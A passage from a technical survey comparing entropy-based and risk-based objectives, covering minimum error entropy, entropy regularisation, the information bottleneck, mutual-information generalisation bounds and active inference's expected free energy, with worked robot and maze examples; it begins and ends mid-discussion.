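Babic's agent is in that position. He measures the entropy of beliefs, and changing a belief changes the possible losses. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, replaces a sure penalty of 0.25 with one of either 0.04 or 0.64. The entropy in the other paper is that of actions with fixed losses, and lowering it makes the agent's choice more predictable. The two accounts can therefore agree about the same system. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the wheel being loose, and always stops, has the highest possible entropy in its beliefs and none in its actions. It loses 5 whether or not the wheel is loose,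 so it takes no risk by either standard.

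## Training criteria that add an entropy term to a loss

Developers also add entropy terms to the losses they use to train models before deployment. Four well-known criteria each use a different quantity: the entropy of a model's errors, the entropy of its outputs, the information its hidden states carry about an input, and the information its parameters carry about the training sample. Risk means expected loss throughout. Each entropy term can improve while the loss gets worse.

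### Minimum error entropy

A regression model predicts a number, and its error e is the true value minus the prediction. Training usually minimises the mean squared error. Minimum error entropy (MEE) instead minimises the entropy of the errors, which makes them as concentrated as possible. Deniz Erdogmus and José Príncipe applied it to adaptive systems in 2002 as part of information-theoretic learning, a programme that replaces variances and covariances with entropies and divergences.

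The criterion normally uses the quadratic Rényi entropy, a relative of Shannon's that is easier to estimate:

H₂(e) = −log ∫ p(e)² de

Nobody knows the density p of the errors, so the algorithm places a small bell curve, or kernel, of width h on each observed error. Apart from a constant that depends only on h, the estimate then comes down to comparing every pair of errors:

H₂ ≈ −log [ (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−(eᵢ − eⱼ)² / 2h²) ]

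A pair of similar errors adds almost 1 to the sum, and a pair that is far apart adds almost nothing. With 10,000 errors, the sum requires 100 million comparisons. In *Quantized Minimum Error Entropy Criterion*, Chen, Xing and colleagues (2017) reduced this number by comparing each error with a short list of representative values. A list of 100 values would need only a million comparisons.

The formula contains only differences between errors, so adding a constant to every error does not change the entropy. A model whose error is always 5 has a squared loss of 25 but an entropy of zero, because its errors are all equal and every pair adds 1. A model whose error is +1 half the time and −1 the other half has a squared loss of 1 and, with h = 1, an entropy of 0.57 nats. MEE therefore ranks the first model higher. Users of the criterion correct the mean separately for this reason, usually by adding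 the average training error to every prediction.

Correcting the entropy minimiser by a constant is not always enough. *Consistency Analysis of an Empirical Minimum Error Entropy Algorithm* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2014) gives a case where the right prediction is zero for every input. For half the inputs, the noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. For the other half, it falls either between −1.5 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.5. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error entropy of 0.98 nats. Shifting the predictions for one half of the inputs by 1 makes one of the outer error ranges overlap the central one, which lowers the entropy to 0.47. The entropy minimiser is therefore wrong, and even after the best constant correction it is off by 0.5 everywhere, which raises the mean squared error from 0.58 to 0.83.

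This cannot happen if the noise has the same distribution for every input. Fan and colleagues also proved that MEE finds the right function, up to a constant, if the kernel width h grows with the sample at a suitable rate, even though estimating the entropy accurately requires h to shrink. *Learning Theory Approach to Minimum Error Entropy Criterion* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2012) had already explained why. When h is large, exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the difference between two errors, is close to 1 − d²/2h². The criterion then penalises squared differences between errors, so it is reliable because it approximately minimises their variance rather than their entropy.

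MEE is most useful relative to squared error when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. If the noise at each input is symmetric and has a single peak, a fixed kernel width suffices under a further technical condition, which the Cauchy distribution meets. Cauchy noise has no finite variance, so the expected squared error is infinite whatever the model predicts. An outlier's influence on the model grows in proportion to its size under squared error, but under MEE the influence of an error c kernel widths from the rest is roughly proportional to c·exp(−c²/2), which is 0.61 at one width, 0.03 at three and practically zero at ten.

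In *Reshaping Action Error Distributions for Reliable Vision-Language-Action Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this property in robot models that turn camera images and an instruction in everyday language into arm movements. They kept squared error to hold the errors near zero and added MEE with a weight α. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks, the average success rate of one small model rose from 52.6% to 63.5%. Four models with over 2 billion parameters already succeeded more than 95% of the time and gained 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. Adding MEE also helped when they corrupted the images or the demonstrated actions with noise.

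The benefit faded when some tasks had 40 demonstrations and others only one. MEE pulls errors toward each other, so where the errors of two tasks overlap, the common task dominates the training of the rare one. Ignoring outliers is useful if they are sensor glitches, but it can be unsafe if they are the few times an arm swings too far, because MEE then gives less weight to the errors that a tail measure of risk would count most.

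*Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle* (Kengne and Wade, 2026) uses the name "minimum error entropy" for a different quantity. It trains a neural network on the loss −log f(e), where f is the density of the noise and is assumed to be known. The average of this loss equals the entropy of the errors plus their KL divergence from the noise. The divergence penalises a constant error, which entropy alone does not. With Gaussian noise, the loss is squared error plus a constant, so the paper's proof that the method learns at nearly the best possible rate in that case gives no reason to prefer it to least squares. The paper describes the problem as still open when the density is unknown, as it usually is.

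### Entropy regularisation

A classifier often has few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), proposed to train it on both by minimising

labelled loss + λ × H(Y|X) on the unlabelled data

The second term rewards the classifier for assigning each unlabelled example to one class with high confidence. Unlabelled inputs can't help fit a model of P(Y|X) unless the modeller assumes some link between where the inputs lie and their labels. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes are well separated, so that the true H(Y|X) is low, and expressed this as a prior probability proportional to exp(−λH). The entropy term is the logarithm of that prior. It pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few examples.

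Training can lower the entropy of a classifier's output, but not the true H(Y|X), which doesn't depend on the classifier. If a classifier raises its probability that a wheel is loose from 0.6 to 0.983 and the wheel is sound, the output entropy falls, but the log loss (−log₂ of the probability given to the right answer) rises from about 1.3 bits to 5.9. The log loss can't be computed without a label, so an unlabeled example contributes only the drop in entropy, and the objective improves even though the prediction got worse.

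Grandvalet and Bengio tested entropy regularisation on artificial data with two classes in 50 dimensions, across 75 combinations of class overlap and sample size. Its average error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier trained on the labelled examples alone and 10.4% when trained with every label. Most of the gain came where the classes overlapped little. On photographs of facial expressions, the error fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

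They also tested a case that violated the assumption, in which the inputs still formed two clusters but the class boundary ran through the middle of both. A rival method that modelled the clusters got worse as unlabelled data accumulated. Entropy regularisation did about as well as training on labels alone, because cross-validation on held-out labelled data set λ close to zero. A system that minimises its output entropy after deployment usually has no labels with which to make this adjustment. If the assumption fails and λ is not reduced, unlabelled data can push accuracy below that of purely supervised training. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) cites evidence of this risk going back to 2003.

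A flexible network can also keep the entropy term low without separating the classes, if its output changes abruptly between neighbouring data points. The average entropy at the data points is then a poor estimate of the entropy over the whole input space, so Grandvalet and Bengio added a smoothness penalty. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes a later remedy for neural networks, which penalises the largest change in output that a small change in the input can cause.

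Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, found two further faults in the term itself. One concerns which examples drive the learning. With two classes, the push that an example gives to the score of its leading class is

p(1 − p) ln [p/(1 − p)]

where p is that class's probability. This is 0.10 at p = 0.6, 0.20 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.99, so the examples about which the classifier is surest, which tend to be the most reliable, soon stop contributing. The other fault is a drift towards classes that are easy to recognise, until the predicted proportions no longer match the real ones. Ma and colleagues rescaled the examples' contributions and subtracted a running average of past predictions to hold back the dominant classes. On six image datasets with few labels, this raised average accuracy over plain entropy minimisation by between 0.8 and 7.2 points.

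### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, applies to a network's internal code. Let T be a hidden state computed from the input X, and let Y be the target. The objective is to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term adds a penalty for every bit of information that T keeps about the input, and the second gives a reward of β for every bit it keeps about the target.

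Suppose the robot receives two independent readings, one from the 90% wheel test and one showing whether a crate holds red or blue paint, and Y is the state of the wheel. A code that passes on both readings carries 2 bits about the input and 0.531 bits about the wheel. Dropping the colour reduces the information about the input to 1 bit and loses no information about the wheel. A constant code carries no information about either, and it scores better than the wheel reading unless β is above 1.88. When β is 1 or less, no code can score better than a constant, because the code T cannot carry more information about Y than it does about X.

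Current methods can also arrive at this degenerate solution. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) derives a training loss whose first term targets I(X;T|Y), the information in the code that is irrelevant to the label. Since T depends on Y only through X, this equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y), the bottleneck objective with β = 1. This term removes information within each class, but a constant code makes it zero. The loss therefore has a second term that keeps the codes spread out by holding their overall distribution to a shape derived from a maximum-entropy prior.

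The bottleneck, like entropy, does not measure how serious an error is. A fault that affects one machine in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a code that misses it entirely loses at most 0.08 bits of relevant information. In *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*, Tran (2026) describes a similar case, an industrial fault detector whose average loss improves while it becomes less sensitive to a rare, serious fault. Tran proposes setting explicit limits on the losses that matter and allowing compression only within them.

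### Bounds based on information about the training sample

A model that fits its training data closely may do worse on new data. The difference between its true loss and its training loss is the generalisation gap. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bounded the average gap by the information that the learned parameters W contain about the training sample S:

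|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, which must be drawn independently from one distribution. Information is measured in nats, and σ limits how widely the loss can vary. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, σ is 1/2. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the result adapts work by Daniel Russo and James Zou on the bias that arises when analysts choose what to report after seeing the data.

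A case with nothing to learn shows how the bound works. Each label is a fair coin flip, and the learner has two rules, "always loose" and "always sound". It trains on an odd number of examples and picks the rule that fits more of them. Its true error is 50% with either rule, but its training error is lower because it chose the rule to fit those examples. The choice carries 1 bit (0.693 nats) of information about the sample.

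| Training examples | Actual gap | Bound from the whole sample | Bound from single examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.256 |
| 25 | 0.081 | 0.118 | 0.081 |

The last column uses a refinement from *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019), which measures the information that W carries about each example separately and averages the resulting bounds. The refined bound is almost exact in this case.

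If a learner picks one of 16 rules, its choice can contain at most ln 16, or 2.77 nats, of information about the training data. With 200 examples, the average gap between training and test error is then at most 8.3 percentage points. If a model retains one bit for each training example, the bound is 59 percentage points however much data it has, which is too loose to be useful for a two-way classifier.

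Low information guarantees a small gap, but the loss can still be large. A learner that ignores the data and always answers "loose" has no gap and may be wrong most of the time. Xu and Raginsky therefore add the information to the training loss, with weight 1/β. Because I(S;W) depends on the unknown source of the data, they replace it with an upper bound, the average KL divergence of the learner's choice from a prior Q fixed in advance. The learner that minimizes this sum has the same exponential form as the policies that stay close to a default. For 16 rules, 200 examples and a uniform prior, a suitable β guarantees an average true error within 17 percentage points of the best rule's. If the prior gives the best rule a probability of one half, the guarantee tightens to 8.3 percentage points.

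PAC-Bayes bounds, a family that dates from the late 1990s, use the same divergence from a prior. They cover the particular sample that the learner received, with a chosen probability, where Xu and Raginsky's bound covers the average over samples. This costs an extra term. One common version gives

gap ≤ √([D(P‖Q) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where P is the learner's distribution over rules. For one rule picked from 16 under a uniform prior, with 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 15 points.

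Mutual-information bounds are much harder to apply to a large network. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) points out that estimating mutual information takes far more samples as the number of parameters grows, and that every sample of W requires a complete training run, although Bu and colleagues describe their bound as easy to estimate in practice. The bound can also be loose even when the estimate is accurate, because, as *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) observes, parameters may contain information about the training data that the network doesn't use to make predictions. For example, storing the whole training set in unused weights would make I(S;W) huge without changing the network's behavior.

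Reusing data is a particular concern for adaptive systems. Xu and Raginsky show that when a system returns to the same sample repeatedly, the information from successive rounds can add up. Ten rounds, each choosing among 16 options that depend on the earlier choices, could reveal 27.7 nats, raising the bound for 200 examples from 8.3 to 26 points. The theorem also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training sample, so it gives no guarantee once conditions change after deployment.

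### Whether compression explains generalisation

A possible explanation based on the bottleneck is that neural networks work on new data because training compresses their hidden states until only what matters for the target remains. Researchers disagree about whether networks compress in this way and how to measure it. Andrew Saxe and colleagues concluded in 2018 that compression during training is not a general explanation for why networks work on new data, and Tran takes the same view in a 2026 review of the field.

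The bottleneck and the generalisation bounds measure different things, which is part of the difficulty. For example, a network could memorise 200 random binary labels and use the stored label as its hidden state. On the training inputs this code keeps 1 bit, all of it about the target, so it is nearly optimal under the bottleneck objective. On new inputs the network is right half the time. Its parameters, however, hold at least 200 bits about the sample, so I(S;W) reveals the memorising that I(X;T) misses. In 2023, Kawaguchi et al. and Sefidgaran et al. published bounds that also account for the function producing the hidden states, or for a sample-dependent description of that function.

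A practical measure of compression can also change when the model's predictions stay the same. Tran uses a proxy based on the variance of the hidden states relative to a fixed amount of noise. For a single activation whose variance is three times that of the noise, the proxy is ½ log₂(1 + 3), or 1 bit. Halving the activation and doubling the weight applied to it leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the proxy to 0.40 bits.

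Tran also trained networks with and without pressure to compress, in 288 runs, and in some cases extra compression increased the loss on held-out data. In a follow-up on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, he penalised a specific kind of irrelevant information. Accuracy on shifted data improved over ordinary training, but most of the gain came from a generic method of balancing the protected losses, which did not target that information. These experiments used small networks, so they don't establish what happens in large ones, but they are evidence against treating a fall in hidden-state entropy as a sign of lower loss on new data.

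## Expected free energy: risk plus ambiguity

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience with the work of Karl Friston. Engineers now use it to design robots and other artificial agents. An active inference agent plans by minimising expected free energy, which combines an entropy term with a risk term. The entropy is mainly that of future observations, and "risk" means the KL divergence of the outcomes the agent predicts from the outcomes it prefers. A "state" here is a condition of the world that the agent cannot observe directly, such as a loose wheel.

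### Two ways to write one number

The designer of such an agent does not write a reward function. Preferences take the form of a probability distribution P̃(o) over observations o, which gives high probability to whatever the agent should bring about. The agent also has a model Q, which predicts the states s and observations o that would follow an action a. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, defines the expected free energy of an action as

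G(a) = E[log Q(s|a) − log P̃(o,s)], where P̃(o,s) = P̃(o) Q(s|o,a)

and the average runs over the agent's own predictions. Substituting the second expression into the first gives

G(a) = −E[log Q(s|o,a) − log Q(s|a)] − E[log P̃(o)]

The first average compares the belief after an observation with the belief before it, so it is the information gain:

G(a) = −I(s;o) − E[log P̃(o)]

Minimising G therefore favours actions that teach the agent something and actions that lead to preferred observations. Two identities turn this into the other common form. The expected log preference, with its sign changed, is a KL divergence plus an entropy, and the information gain is a difference of two entropies:

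−E[log P̃(o)] = D(Q(o|a)‖P̃(o)) + H(o)

I(s;o) = H(o) − H(o|s)

When both go into the formula for G, H(o) appears once with each sign and cancels:

G(a) = D(Q(o|a)‖P̃(o)) + H(o|s)

The first term is the risk. The second, called ambiguity, is the conditional entropy of observations given states. It is high when an action leads to places where the sensors are noisy.

Risk and ambiguity each contain one part of the formula for information gain, H(o) − H(o|s). Risk includes −H(o), which rewards varied observations, and ambiguity is H(o|s), which penalizes noise. Neither part alone measures how much the agent learns. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* accordingly describes exploration and exploitation as "overlapping as opposed to additive imperatives".

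### A safe action and an informative one

Suppose again that the robot's wheel is loose with probability 0.5. The robot can roll forward slowly, which carries a 1% chance of a collision but makes its wobble sensor give a random reading. Or it can swerve, which makes the sensor 90% accurate but raises the chance of a collision to 5%. Collisions do not depend on the wheel or the reading. The designer's preferred distribution gives collisions a probability of 1% and the two readings 50% each.

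| In bits | Roll slowly | Swerve | Roll slowly, sensor stuck on "steady" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference, sign changed | 1.081 | 1.346 | 1.081 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Risk | 0 | 0.060 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguity | 1.081 | 0.755 | 0.081 |
| Expected free energy | 1.081 | 0.815 | 1.081 |

The robot swerves because half a bit of information outweighs the extra collisions. It would roll slowly instead if swerving caused a collision more than about 9% of the time.

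The last column shows how the two parts of the information gain work. A random sensor and a stuck one are equally uninformative and give the same expected free energy. The lack of information counts as ambiguity when the sensor is random and as a full bit of risk when it is stuck, even though the robot is no more likely to hit anything. The risk arises because the designer's distribution includes both readings and the robot now receives only one.

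The designer also sets the penalty for a collision by choosing its preferred probability. At 1%, the penalty is 6.6 bits. Lowering the probability to one in a million raises the penalty to 19.9 bits. The expected free energies then become 1.199 for rolling and 1.466 for swerving, so the robot rolls slowly. The sharpness of the preferred distribution sets the balance between information and preferences, even though the formula has no explicit weight for it.

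### When this risk means harm

Risk in this sense can follow harm closely if the designer builds the preferences from losses. Let P̃(o) be proportional to exp(−βL(o)), where L(o) is the loss from an observed outcome. Then, apart from a constant,

risk = β × expected loss − H(o)

G = β × expected loss − I(s;o)

The whole objective is then expected loss minus a bonus for information. The risk term alone ranks actions by expected loss only if their outcomes have equal entropy; otherwise it also favours more varied outcomes. In the wheel example, a robot that never collided would have 0.014 bits of collision risk, while one that collided 1% of the time would have none, because that is the collision rate in the preferred distribution. The full objective still favours never colliding, since this also removes 0.081 bits of ambiguity.

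Many preferred distributions are not derived from losses. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested agents whose preferences gave a probability of 0.998 to a reward, 0.001 to a loss and 0.001 to nothing happening. An agent with these preferences treats a loss and an uneventful step as equally bad. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, gave their agents uniform preferences over position and energy, except for a low probability on running out of energy, which kills the agent. Risk tracks death here because the modellers wrote it into the preferences. Their active inference agents mostly stayed near one of two food sources, where they could eat and find out whether food was present.

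Another difficulty is that harm can go unrecorded by any sensor. If preferences are defined over observations, a collision that the bumper misses is not penalised. Some versions of the theory, including the one in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025), avoid this by defining preferences over states instead, but the agent still needs a model that can identify the harmful state. De Vries and colleagues note that the two versions are different objective functions. According to Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, the version with preferences over states is always at least as large as the other. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) lists four published formulations and sets out the problem of finding one definition from which all four follow. Two papers that both report minimising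 "risk plus ambiguity" may therefore have used different objectives.

### Comparison with expected reward

Advocates of expected free energy claim that it makes agents both curious and cautious. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small T-shaped maze. One upper arm pays the agent $1,000 for each step it spends there, and the other costs it $1,000 per step. The agent starts in the middle without knowing which arm pays, but a cue at the bottom reveals this. It can make two moves. If it goes to the cue first and then to the paying arm, it is certain to get $1,000. If it tries an arm first, it also learns which one pays, and it ends up with either $2,000 or nothing after the second move.

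| Objective | First move | Total payoff | Seeks information | Avoids risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Any of the four places | $2,000 (25%), $1,000 (31%), $0 (38%), −$1,000 (6%) | No | No |
| Expected reward plus information gain | The cue or either arm | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, a third each | Yes | No |
| Expected free energy | The cue | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |

"Risk" changes meaning in the last column, where it refers to a possible large loss among options with the same average payoff.

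Maximising expected reward can achieve more than the first row suggests. Da Costa and colleagues' reward maximiser is indifferent between the four places because each has an average payoff of zero on the first move. A planner that added up the rewards from both moves, and let the second move depend on what it saw after the first, would expect $1,000 from starting with the cue or an arm and $0 from staying in the middle first. It would seek information without any bonus for doing so, just as the robot in the earlier example ran the wheel test because it lowered the robot's expected loss.

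The last row is also doubtful. If log preference rises in proportion to dollars, the expected log preference is expected reward plus a constant, and expected free energy becomes the same objective as expected reward plus information gain. Going to the cue first then scores the same as going to an arm first. Da Costa and colleagues put preferences on states, but this does not break the tie. Both first moves lead to the same average log preference and the same uncertainty about the state. Ambiguity is zero after either move, because the state fully determines what the agent sees. It is also zero in the middle of the maze, although they describe staying there as more ambiguous. To choose the cue, the agent needs preferences that weigh a $1,000 loss slightly more heavily than a $1,000 gain.

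They concede that both reward-based agents leave the middle if the designer scores it at −$1, and that both behave exactly as the active inference agent does if the designer also scores the loss at −$1,001 instead of −$1,000. But they argue that such adjustments are arbitrary, since −$1,005 would work equally well in this maze but might lead to different behaviour in a complex environment, and that tuning rewards by hand is difficult. They would rather keep the true payoffs and build caution into the objective. However, the designer of an active inference agent must also decide how to convert dollars into probabilities, and that decision is open to the same objection.

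Later experiments give better evidence for the information-seeking part. Kouw ran 200 trials of a T-maze in which the better arm gave a reward 98% of the time. The expected free energy agent always visited the cue and reached the better arm in two steps, with an average return of 1.92. The Q-MDP baseline averaged 1.22 and guessed the wrong arm in 18% of trials. Q-MDP plans as if all uncertainty will disappear without any effort to gather information, so the experiment shows that seeking information helps, but not that the expected free energy agent outperforms a reward maximiser that plans for what it will learn.

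Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested that kind of planning in a maze where a cue reveals which of two places holds a reward, after which the agent continues from a random position. The reward is 1 for the right place, −1 for the wrong one and 0.33 for a safe exit. Agents without an information term did not seek the cue. Agents that fixed their moves in advance could not use the cue reliably, because the right moves depended on where they landed. Only agents that combined an information term with plans that branch on future states solved the maze.

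### Chosen or derived

Many proponents regard expected free energy as more than a useful formula. In the theory, perception minimises the *variational* free energy, which is an upper bound on the surprise of an observation. An agent can compute this bound without knowing the observation's exact probability. If action minimised the same quantity for the future, curiosity would follow from a general principle and would not have to be added separately.

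Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it does not follow. They take the variational free energy, keep its terms and average over future observations:

E[log Q(s|o) − log P̃(o,s)]

This quantity, called the free energy of the future, contains the belief *after* the observation, Q(s|o), whereas expected free energy contains the belief *before* it, Q(s|a). Expected free energy therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so curiosity is built into its definition. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, as the theory requires. Subtracting the information gain normally makes expected free energy a lower bound instead, so minimising it can widen the gap between it and expected surprise.

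Millidge and colleagues also split the free energy of the future into an accuracy term and a penalty on information gain, and conclude that it discourages exploration. With the preference model used above, the penalty cancels part of the accuracy term, leaving only the expected log preference. For the robot, this is the first row of the table (1.081 bits against 1.346), so it would roll slowly.

As a replacement, they propose the divergence of the predicted future from the desired one, D(Q(o,s|a)‖P̃(o,s)). They say it has the same information gain as expected free energy, plus an extra attraction to noisy observations. If the agent's inference is exact and it uses the same preference model, this extra attraction cancels the ambiguity, and the divergence equals the risk term alone. The robot would again roll slowly, because that has zero risk, while swerving has a risk of 0.060 bits. Kouw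 reports the same cancellation when he restores the form of a proper variational free energy.

Kenny finds a similar problem in the usual derivations. The first step assumes that the agent's belief about the state is about the same before and after an observation, which is odd for an objective meant to reward learning. A second approximation leads to the standard form. Without either approximation, the result is the divergence between predicted and preferred states plus H(o), which penalises varied observations. Kenny recommends using a single KL divergence for both perception and action. The criticism has had some effect. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) still introduces expected free energy as roughly the free energy of a future time step, but acknowledges that this is "not entirely correct".

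### Replies from physics and from inference

Some proponents reply with a derivation from physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) considers a system that has settled into a steady pattern of behaviour, and shows that the expected free energy of a course of action is an upper bound on its surprise, and equals it when there is no ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues make the two exactly equal by assuming that the state of the environment fully determines the agent's observations and actions. The probability of a course of action is then exp(−G), where "preferences" means what the system typically does and sees.

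This answers the objection only in part. The proof assumes that the state determines the observation, which makes the ambiguity term, H(o|s), zero. That assumption does not apply to practical active inference agents, which use models with noisy sensors. The derivation also describes systems that already behave in a regular way, and does not specify which preferences an engineer should give a new one.

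De Vries and colleagues try to recover expected free energy by changing the agent's model instead of the objective. They keep the ordinary variational free energy but multiply the model by extra factors called epistemic priors. The factor exp(H(s|a)) favours plans whose future states are uncertain, exp(−H(o|s)) favours states that produce clear observations, and a third factor favours observations that are informative about the model's parameters. With these factors, the variational free energy becomes the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity cost for changing beliefs. Dropping the information terms gives KL control, which only steers towards preferred states, and dropping the risk term gives Lindley's approach to designing experiments.

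The practical benefit is that one algorithm can handle both perception and planning, and can return a usable answer if it has to stop early. The result is weaker as an answer to Millidge and colleagues. Unlike ordinary priors, the epistemic priors depend on beliefs that the agent is still computing, and de Vries and colleagues chose them to produce expected free energy, which moves the choice from the objective to the model. A later paper with the same title, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), presents the result as a proposition rather than a theorem and adds an explicit assumption about how the agent's beliefs factorise.

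Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, make the addition easier to see. They show that the new objective is the ordinary variational free energy plus two entropy corrections at each step,

−H(next state | current state, action) + H(observation | state, parameters)

so minimising it rewards actions with unpredictable results and penalises noisy observations. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) finds that proper planning needs a further correction, the entropy of the action given the current state, because variational free energy otherwise rewards the agent for acting at random.

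Kouw derives the information term from a constraint. His agent must expect at least as much information as the entropy of its preferred distribution, and the solution weights information gain by how hard that requirement is to meet. A weight of 1 reproduces expected free energy, and a weight of zero removes the information term. Expected free energy is therefore one of a family of trade-offs, and the constraint alone does not imply a weight of 1.

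### When the information term is constant

In one widely used class of models the curiosity can disappear even with the full formula. A linear-Gaussian model assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current one plus normally distributed noise, and that the sensors work the same way. For a single variable measured directly, the information gain in nats is

I = ½ ln(1 + V/R)

where V is the variance of the predicted state and R is the variance of the sensor noise. An action that pushes the robot forward changes where it expects to be but leaves both variances alone, so every push offers the same information. The ambiguity, ½ ln(2πeR), is constant as well. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, proved that expected free energy then reduces to KL control plus a constant. In *The SIGReg Objective as Variational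 Free Energy* (2026), an analysis of AI world models that predict the future in a learned internal code, ambiguity is constant for the same reason: the noise does not depend on the state.

Koudahl and colleagues extend their conclusion to actions that multiply the state instead of adding to it, but it is less secure there. If all the variances start at 1, multiplying the state by 3 instead of 1 raises the information gain from 0.55 to 1.20 nats. Ambiguity stays at 1.42 nats, and they infer that the agent has no drive to explore. But the extra information gain appears in the risk term as a larger H(o). This still counts in the action's favor, although the penalty for missing the goal may be greater.

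Corva restores the information term for ordinary pushes by letting the sensor noise depend on the state. In his example the noise variance is 1 + x², where x is the agent's position, so the sensor is most accurate at zero. The predicted variance of the position is 2 whether the agent stays at zero or moves to x = 2. Staying gives a noise variance of 1 and an information gain of 0.55 nats, while moving gives a noise variance of 5 and a gain of 0.17 nats. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer positions where its sensor is less noisy. The calculation uses a standard simplification, taking the noise at the predicted position instead of averaging over the agent's possible positions.

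Control engineers have studied the same effect since the 1960s as dual control, in which an action both steers a system and changes how well the controller can know its state. Corva treats the constant information term as the absence of this effect. Whether an agent explores at all therefore depends on its sensor model. If a robot uses a linear-Gaussian model in which its camera works equally well in light and darkness, minimising expected free energy gives the robot no reason to switch on a lamp before it searches a room.

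## Weights, ratios and constraints between information and harm

Outside active inference, most designers have to choose explicitly how to trade information against harm. They can combine the two in a weighted sum, minimise the harm done per bit of information gained, or seek information only within a limit on harm. Entropy in these methods is the entropy of the system's beliefs, except in Tran's method, which compresses hidden states. Risk means expected loss unless stated otherwise.

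### One weight for every decision

The hazardous wheel test yields 0.531 bits and raises the robot's expected loss from 5 to 5.5. An objective with weight α on information scores the test at 0.531α − 5.5 and stopping at −5, so the robot tests once α exceeds 0.94 loss units per bit. Raising α from 0.9 to 1 therefore changes its decision from stopping to testing. A change of units can also reverse the decision. If the software computes information in nats, the test yields 0.368 and scores −5.13 at α = 1, so the robot stops.

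The threshold of 0.94 applies only to this test. In general, the robot runs a 90% wheel test whenever the added loss is below 1.5 + 0.531α. The reading saves 1.5 loss units on the current decision, and the 0.531α term is a bonus for possible later uses. No single α is right for every case. If the robot will never face the choice again, α should be zero. If a repair lasts only a day and the robot must choose again tomorrow with the wheel in the same condition, today's reading saves another 1.5, so α should be 2.8 loss units per bit. A robot with years of work ahead should therefore accept more harm for the same information than one about to be scrapped.

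A weighted sum with positive weights guarantees efficiency, meaning that no available option offers both more information and less harm than the chosen one. But it puts no ceiling on harm, and it can pass over sensible compromises. Suppose a robot can do nothing, run a gentle test that yields 0.4 bits and causes 0.6 units of harm, or run a violent test that yields 1 bit and causes 1 unit of harm. The gentle test beats doing nothing only if α, the weight on information relative to harm, is above 1.5, and it beats the violent test only if α is below 0.67, so no weight ever selects it. A robot told to learn as much as possible while causing at most 0.7 units of harm would run the gentle test.

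*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório et al., 2026) weights risk differently for each robot in a team. A robot scores a route by the information it would gather, minus a penalty for covering the same ground as its teammates and minus its own assigned value λ times the sum of the hazard probabilities along the route. A robot with λ = 1 will enter a spot with a 20% chance of a hazard for anything above 0.2 units of information, while one with λ = 10 requires more than 2 units. Each robot also counts its teammates' scores, weighted by their value relative to its own, so that less valuable robots take risks on behalf of more valuable ones. In simulations, this shifted risk towards the less valuable robots while the team mapped about as much ground as before.

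However, the assigned values count twice. Under the paper's assumptions, the team maximises the sum of each robot's score times its value. If one robot is worth ten times as much as another, its discoveries count ten times as much and its hazards count a hundred times as much. A designer who set λ to each robot's price would probably not expect this.

### A weight that rises with uncertainty

Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, propose that the system's uncertainty set the weight. Their example is a four-legged robot on wheels that drifts off course. Either its estimate of its position is wrong or one of its wheels is loose. The robot needs to know how its wheels behave to locate itself, but it needs to know where it has moved to diagnose the wheels. They call this circular problem the epistemic trap.

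Their objective has the same three parts as the generic one:

task reward + α(κ) × information gain about the dynamics − λ × risk

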